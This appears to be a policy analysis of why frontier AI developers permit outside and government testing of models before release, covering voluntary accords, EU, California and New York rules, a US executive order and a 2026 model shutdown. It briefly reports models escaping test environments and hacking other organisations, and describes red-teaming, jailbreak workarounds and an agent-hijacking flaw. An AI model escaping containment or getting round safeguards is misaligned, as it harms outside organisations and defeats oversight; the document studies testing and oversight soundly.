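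Developers still faced other threats of regulation after the federal threat ended, so the change was not a clean test of the theory. State legislators were introducing large numbers of AI bills, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The EU was also bringing in its own rules. OpenAI's letter to Newsom shows how a developer could use a voluntary agreement with Washington to resist state regulation as the threat moved from Washington to the states. The theory fits the events of 2025 only if the threat is widened to include governments almost everywhere, which makes the theory much harder to disprove.

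Pressure in Washington returned in 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. Altman met congressional leaders the same week, when a bipartisan pair of representatives were circulating a draft AI bill (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August, according to Forlini (2026), the administration was drafting a voluntary process for vetting models before release and planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. The accord followed in September.

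By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In the pollution model, these incidents made it easier to campaign for a law, so the companies had to offer more. They still offered little, which the theory can also explain, because the president was hardly threatening them. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

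But if the threat was so weak, it's less clear why the companies needed to sign. Perhaps the president needed the accord more than they did. A government that doesn't want to legislate can point to a promise as proof that it has acted, and few companies would refuse a White House request to sign one page. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the safety failures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave another reason, which was to assure the public that the technology was trustworthy. If that was the reason, the accord was mostly about reputation.

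### Voluntary testing as a trial run

Voluntary testing can also make later regulation easier. Lawmakers can't sensibly require a test that hardly anyone outside the developers knows how to run. Voluntary work gives evaluators practice and shows officials what a reasonable requirement might look like. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the 2023 promises in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, hoping that binding ones would follow. Some of the Seoul commitments later became law in a recognisable form. Companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they would manage severe risks, and in September 2025 California made this a legal duty for large frontier developers through SB 53.

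Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. In February 2026 it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who oppose strict state AI laws. Anthropic may partly want an advantage over rivals that test less, but that would still be a reason to support binding rules rather than try to prevent them.

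The accord doesn't settle whether developers promise testing to keep binding rules away. Its signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

However, voluntary testing can serve as a trial run for legislation only if lawmakers can see the results. The accord apparently allows companies to keep their auditors' findings private, and the administration chose not to publish its vetting framework, so members of Congress would have little from either on which to base a bill. Companies that want testing to remain voluntary benefit from this secrecy, even if they didn't ask for it.

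OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest in the study by Wang and colleagues. Both had documented outside testing and given the government access to their models, yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic cautiously favoured it. A wish to avoid regulation may well explain what OpenAI asked of California in 2025. But it can't be the general reason developers let outsiders test their models, because Anthropic did about as much testing while asking for a law that would require it.

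## How much testing happens because a law requires it, or soon may?

By late 2026, no law in the EU, California or New York flatly required a frontier developer to have outsiders test a model before release. The EU comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and under a voluntary code that most leading Western developers have signed, outsiders should normally take part. California requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. A company may also arrange tests because it expects a stricter law. This motive is the hardest to detect, because a company preparing for a law behaves much like one that simply wants the tests.

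### What the EU requires

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. However, the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a company could in principle comply using only its own staff.

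The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is much more specific. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

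An appendix to the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the rules on outside evaluators. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, test for them, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Independent external evaluators must run tests alongside the company's own staff, with two exceptions.

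One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and it must raise no materially different risk scenario. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship probably would not, since developers usually sell flagships on being more capable. One weakness of the exception is that a model released before the Code came out can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

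The other exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may then continue without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risks. Because there are so few evaluators, companies could use this exception quite often.

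Evaluators must get "adequate" access, which depends on the risk and the method. The Code's examples include access to the model's chain of thought, its activations (the numbers inside the network as it works), and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the Code qualifies these examples with "as appropriate", so a company could argue that a particular test needs only ordinary access. The Code is firmer about time, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The company must also provide enough computing power and engineering help, and it may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

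The signatory then describes all this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release the model, and why it chose those evaluators or used none. The AI Office normally gets the report by the day the model goes on the market, and sometimes up to 15 business days later. It therefore learns about the testing too late to approve or block the release, which remains the developer's decision.

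The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They generally cannot delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. For tests before release, the Code instead leaves existing confidentiality agreements in place, which a developer can negotiate while it still controls access to the model.

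### Who signed, and who enforces it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the full Code. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety". That chapter contains the rules on outside evaluators, so those rules were evidently not the reason xAI didn't sign the rest.

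Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). His criticism has some merit when applied to outside testing, since the Act itself allows internal testing.

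Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. A company that signed therefore didn't necessarily want outside testing. It may only have preferred known obligations to an argument with the Commission.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Commission has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting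 of the Safety and Security chapter wanted 100 in the AI safety unit.

The first enforcement case may be about how companies run their own tests. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission says only that it is still assessing the companies' replies.

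The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The questions reported so far are about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. They don't appear to be about whether either company used enough outside evaluators, so the Code's rules on outside evaluators remain unenforced.

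### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe any third-party involvement. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy this requirement. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

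SB 53 could compel testing in one indirect way. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties. If the framework promises outside testing, the company breaks the law by skipping it. But the company writes the framework and can later change it.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but this would not necessarily have involved testing an unreleased model. The final law left the audits out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without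 robust outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final law has no third-party audit requirement and imposes lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its transparency reports must disclose the same information as California's, including how far third-party evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, so the requirements may grow.

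| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to use outside evaluators | For Code signatories, with two exceptions | None | None |
| Duty to disclose their role | To the AI Office | To the public | To the public |
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
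| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. When Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three months later, Congress had not passed a replacement. If federal law displaced both statutes, developers would no longer have to report on outside testing, but neither statute requires them to do any.

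### Has the law changed what developers do?

Outside evaluators appeared in system cards well before the EU duty took effect in August 2025, which suggests that these laws did not cause the testing. OpenAI described ARC's work on GPT-4 in March 2023, and Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 before the EU duty applied. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, so its outside biology specialists must have started earlier.

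The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 looks closer to what the Code describes. METR received the model's chain of thought and a version that apparently had its refusals removed, both among the Code's examples. However, OpenAI had already given the biology specialists a version of GPT-5 that refused nothing. The private red-teaming organisations got access to GPT-5.6 Sol 17 weekdays before the limited preview and 26 before general release. The Code's 20 days fall between the two, so these dates don't show that OpenAI planned its schedule around the Code.

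Comparing companies is also difficult. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares models from eight companies with the Code's requirements. Four of the models came out before August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The later four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already using outside testers, and from two Chinese companies that had not signed the Code. Any difference between the earlier and later models could therefore be due to differences between the companies.

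SB 53 also makes system cards less reliable as evidence, because it requires developers to report outside testing. From 2026, developers may mention such testing more often without doing more of it. The Model Reports would be better evidence of the EU's influence, because signatories that used no outside evaluators must explain why in them, but the public sees at most a summary.

Meta may be the most useful comparison because it rejected the Code, but in 2026 it still let Apollo examine Muse Spark and took part in METR's review of AI agents used inside companies. This suggests that a developer can have enough reason to use outsiders without signing up to a rule that requires it. The comparison is imperfect because Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, and a report from Apollo could help it show that it does.

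In November 2025, after signing the Code, OpenAI gave its reasons for outside testing and did not mention the law. But a company gains little from telling customers that it tests its products only because it has to.

### Preparing before a law arrives

Developers had early warning that the Code might call for external testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft, in November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". That was nine months before the duty to evaluate took effect and 21 months before the Commission could impose fines. METR also published a template safety framework that developers could copy, and based one version on the Code's third draft, before the final text existed. METR (2025) later updated the template.

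Starting early makes practical sense. A developer with no evaluators lined up might need 20 business days for a public call and another 20 for the tests. Those eight weeks don't include the time to negotiate contracts, check the evaluators' security and fix problems like those Anthropic had with ARC in 2023. Eight weeks is a long delay in this industry, and a developer with a regular evaluator can avoid at least half of it.

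Early testing can also help a company influence the rules. The Commission offered developers dedicated workshops while the experts were drafting the Code, and a company that had worked with evaluators could say from experience which requirements were practical. According to the European think tank interface, mandatory outside assessment was arguably the most disputed measure in the process, and industry opposition was mounting. The final Code kept the requirement but with the two exceptions. People outside the negotiations cannot easily tell whether industry pressure led to them.

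The Code also often calls for signatories to match the "state of the art", so what the leading developers do voluntarily can become the standard for everyone else. This could hurt rivals that start late, especially if the experienced evaluators are already busy. But a latecomer qualifies for an exception if it searches properly and can't find an evaluator, which removes much of the leaders' advantage.

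Companies also influence lawmakers. New laws increasingly build on the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. So when a company's practice matches a new law, lawmakers may have copied the practice from the company.

Anticipation of the EU's AI Act can't explain how outside testing began, because OpenAI shared GPT-2 with researchers two years before the European Commission proposed the law. Anticipation is harder to rule out as a cause of testing in 2025 and 2026, when the EU's rules arrived at the same time as more dangerous models and new agreements with governments. Developers also tend to release the same model in many countries, so there is rarely an American version not subject to the EU's rules to use as a comparison.

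The law probably matters more for whether testing continues. Before August 2025, OpenAI or Anthropic could have dropped its outside evaluators without explaining why to anyone. As signatories, they would now have to justify doing so to the AI Office for each new flagship model, and the Commission can fine them if it decides they have broken the Act.

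## What do developers gain from showing models to governments before release?

The US and British governments both have institutes that test AI models, and no law in either country obliges a developer to submit one before release. A developer that does so anyway may hope that officials will be more willing to do it favours and that government departments will buy more of its products. Its engineers may also get a say in the tests that other companies later have to pass. Officials who have already examined a model should be less likely to panic when it comes out.

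In exchange, officials learn a great deal about the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own red teaming. Federal computers holding this information would also attract hackers. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* doubts that the benefits are clear enough for such an exchange to work.

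### What the agreements commit anyone to

Britain set up what is now UK AISI after hosting the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed that governments should test models before release. In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and then with OpenAI. Both covered cooperation with UK AISI and plans to explore using the company's models in public services, which could lead to sales. But OpenAI's memorandum was not legally binding and did not commit the government to buy anything.

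In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar memorandums giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover the other frontier developers or provide for public access to the tests. The blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, and describes a practical barrier to release as already forming without any licensing law.

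In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, changed the US centre's purpose and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He wanted it to be the industry's main contact in government and to concentrate on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, including those from foreign models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

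OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the centre under a president who had revoked his predecessor's AI order and had little interest in AI safety as the Biden administration understood it. This is consistent with the companies valuing the relationship regardless of the centre's purpose. But tests for hacking and biological weapons are useful to developers whether or not they are called safety tests, so the centre's expertise could also explain why the companies stayed.

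### The June order and the Fable 5 shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. President Trump responded by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

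Developers can then voluntarily ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The 30 days come before the first release to outside organisations, which may be well before the public release. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

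Officials had 60 days to design the framework. They had used only ten of them when the government acted against Anthropic.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had abilities similar to Mythos's but came with safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around some of the safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

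According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique behind the suspension order had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

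The administration gave a very different account. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A senior White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Neither account is easy to check, because the government never publicly identified a specific threat.

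Either way, giving the government early access did not protect Anthropic from an unwelcome surprise. If the officials are right, the company erred by refusing to pause when they asked, and letting them test the model did not make up for that.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Atlantic Council reports that, under the terms in Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities. Anthropic had gone 19 days without its most important product and got it back after agreeing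 to show the government more. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

### What OpenAI got for waiting

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable 5 shutdown, according to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Only 20 partners would get the model at first, and Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz. Lutnick also phoned Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware.

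Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", as it wrote in a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. But it also wrote that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

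This statement describes an exchange about as directly as a company is likely to in public. OpenAI wanted to be able to release its product, and it did not mention goodwill or contracts.

The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release a day later. OpenAI waited 13 days after the limited preview, compared with Anthropic's 19, and did not have to take a model away from paying customers. This looks like a reward for cooperating, but two cases are weak evidence. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, and there was no reported jailbreak of GPT-5.6 to worry officials.

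### Is this licensing?

In early August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had met its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but the administration did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Adam Conner had already argued, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework was voluntary in name only. In his view, no single step amounted to licensing, but through the combined steps the administration was deciding what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when companies could release them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had made much the same argument in June, and called the result the worst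 kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

The newsletter hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, puts more weight on incentives than on threats. The benchmark is classified, so a developer must take part to find out whether its model is covered. Taking part may bring a commercial advantage, because the government helps choose the trusted partners. The newsletter also considers the possibility that the framework becomes irrelevant.

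The disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the order counts against this less than it appears to, because it limits only what Section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves any power that a department already has by law, and the Commerce Department used existing export-control powers to shut down Fable 5. The disclaimer can therefore be accurate about the order without protecting developers.

"Licensing" isn't quite the right word either, because a licence normally protects its holder. A drug company with an approved drug knows what it had to prove and can usually appeal if the regulator withdraws approval. Anthropic let the US government test Fable 5 before launch, but lost the model three days after release under unpublished criteria. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

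Showing models to the government is therefore voluntary in law, but an American developer that refuses to show a model that is very good at hacking has good reason to fear for its release. The government has publicly used export controls this way against only one company, but that may be enough to worry other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic faced no such threat when they signed up in August 2024, so that decision is better evidence of what they wanted than anything they agreed to after 12 June 2026.

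The threat could also reduce testing. The Atlantic Council points out that companies may stop sharing information if that information can trigger enforcement against them. It wants the government to publish its criteria, give Congress a written finding within 48 hours of any emergency order, and let such orders expire after 30 days unless the government has new evidence. In its statement protesting the shutdown, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

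### A say in the standards

Developers that work with government testers may also influence how those testers judge models. After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common system for rating jailbreaks. According to Quartz, the system would score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

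Such a scale would have helped Anthropic in June. By the company's account, the jailbreak that worried officials was narrow and unlocked no capability that other public models lacked, so it would have scored low on at least the first two measures. A company therefore has a reason to help write the scale, though that doesn't make it a bad one, since officials needed some way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

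In its June blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI proposed that Congress make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models, and that CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better AI systems. Khan describes the legal part of the plan as "reverse federalism," in which Congress would copy recent and pending state laws into federal law and then bar the states from making their own. OpenAI would then deal with one federal evaluator it already knew instead of separate state evaluators.

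Officials are more likely to listen to a company whose models they have tested, especially when they have few experts of their own. A company can still lobby for standards without submitting any models, and Nvidia or Meta could have made the same proposals.

The advantage may be smaller under the June order, which has the NSA set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency also decides which models cross it, with no outside check on either judgement. The paper proposes involving federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners.

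### When Washington asked developers to keep models from Britain

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), a senior US official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

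The companies' response is less certain. Kelly reported that UK AISI would not get access and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to it for the second time in a month, but neither company answered a request to confirm the story.

The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with June, when UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and examined GPT-5.6. The Americans may have tested each model first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

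On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, again with no comment from the companies or the White House.

Before September, UK AISI's access was some of the better evidence that developers wanted more from government testing than to avoid trouble with governments. Britain could not stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept sending UK AISI their models. They likely did so because UK AISI was skilled at breaking safeguards and because they hoped for British government business. If both companies did hold back their models in September, they valued that help less than good relations with Washington. That was probably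 a sensible choice for a company that had seen Fable 5 become unavailable in one evening, but it made UK AISI's access depend on the US government, which was not a party to the British agreements.

### Testing did not buy peace with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good test of whether giving governments early access to models earns a developer goodwill. Anthropic wanted limits on how the military could use Claude, and by February 2026 they were in open conflict. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court, and the case was still ongoing that summer.

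Throughout this time, Anthropic had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department. If giving the government access earned general goodwill, Anthropic should have benefited, since it had been one of the first two companies to offer that access. But the Pentagon's use of a label meant for foreign adversaries seems to show little restraint, though it might have been harsher without the agreement.

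Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in August 2024 to show their models to the same institute. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate its own contract. The difference in what each company would accept in a contract, rather than testing, explains why OpenAI won the work and Anthropic lost it.

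The agreement also did not help much within the Commerce Department, whose testing centre worked with Anthropic while its export-control bureau ordered the June shutdown. A developer's good relationship with a few government scientists does not necessarily extend to the officials who can act against it.

Some critics wondered whether the shutdown was part of the feud. Transformer wrote that a jailbreak had probably alarmed officials, but that it was hard to tell whether they acted out of concern for safety or to damage a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress thinks the action may have been legitimate, but sees little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, even though OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, which weakens the case that the shutdown was purely a vendetta.

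Anthropic kept cooperating after March and let the government test Fable 5 before the June launch, although the Pentagon's label was still in place. A company that saw testing mainly as a way to earn goodwill might have questioned whether to continue. Anthropic's decision is consistent with a real interest in the results, but it may also have wanted to keep whatever support it still had in Washington.

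### Who the American testers answer to

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports on the US centre's unsettled year. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

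The change had been under way for months. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

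Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Cairncross's office also reportedly asked developers to withhold their models from Britain. The officials who decide whether to seek a delay would therefore also supervise the people who produce the evidence for it.

Critics told the AP that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. After the Anthropic dispute, a developer might also worry that officials would exaggerate a finding to punish it. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre would benefit from both, and its advice is of little use if it doesn't reach the people making decisions.

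A test by this centre is now more useful to a developer that wants an easier launch, because the results go almost straight to the officials who might object, though it is less likely to persuade anyone else that the model is safe. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a result, but outsiders are unlikely to notice such a change while the centre publishes nothing.

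## What can outside experts find that a developer cannot?

The simplest explanation for external testing is that outsiders may find faults that a developer's own staff would miss, and the developer may want to know about them before someone exploits them.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders most often add specialist knowledge to a company's own testing. Few AI companies have much need for a permanent team of virologists, and bringing in specialists spares them from keeping a large staff for every possible risk. The Forum thinks outsiders are especially useful in classified fields, where a company may lack both data and experts. Government testers can also work in secure facilities that a company may not have.

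Outsiders are also less likely to share a developer's assumptions. The Forum says that when they repeat a company's tests, they often find mistakes in how the company ran them, or results that change when a prompt is worded slightly differently. OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". These are the industry's own reasons, but they can be checked against several published cases.

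### Judging nuclear secrets

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of something a company can't judge alone. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government declassifies it. Courts have never fully settled how far this binds private citizens. Only people with a government clearance may see this information, so if Claude described part of a bomb, Anthropic's ordinary staff could not lawfully check the description against the real design.

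In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list in a form it could legally share, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

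To protect its users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts, and the NNSA checked that the labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct.

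These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. If the classifier gave false alarms 2% of the time, a test of that size would have about a one in five chance of showing none. When run on some of Anthropic's real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together recognised them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know it was running.

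Anthropic needed the NNSA for this work and could not have replaced it with more internal testing. The announcement describes the classifier in detail but omits what the year of red teaming showed about Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Those findings may be secret.

### What government testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products. The companies had given the institutes access under voluntary agreements.

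CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Its team, which combined experts in conventional security and in AI, then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

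CAISI's red teaming of ChatGPT Agent is a good example of outsiders finding something the developer had missed, but it took place after OpenAI had launched the product. CAISI also had early access, which helped it understand the system.

UK AISI started earlier, in May 2025. It attacked the safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons, and continued through both launches that summer. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that would have banned UK AISI's accounts. The two teams met roughly every week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of attacks.

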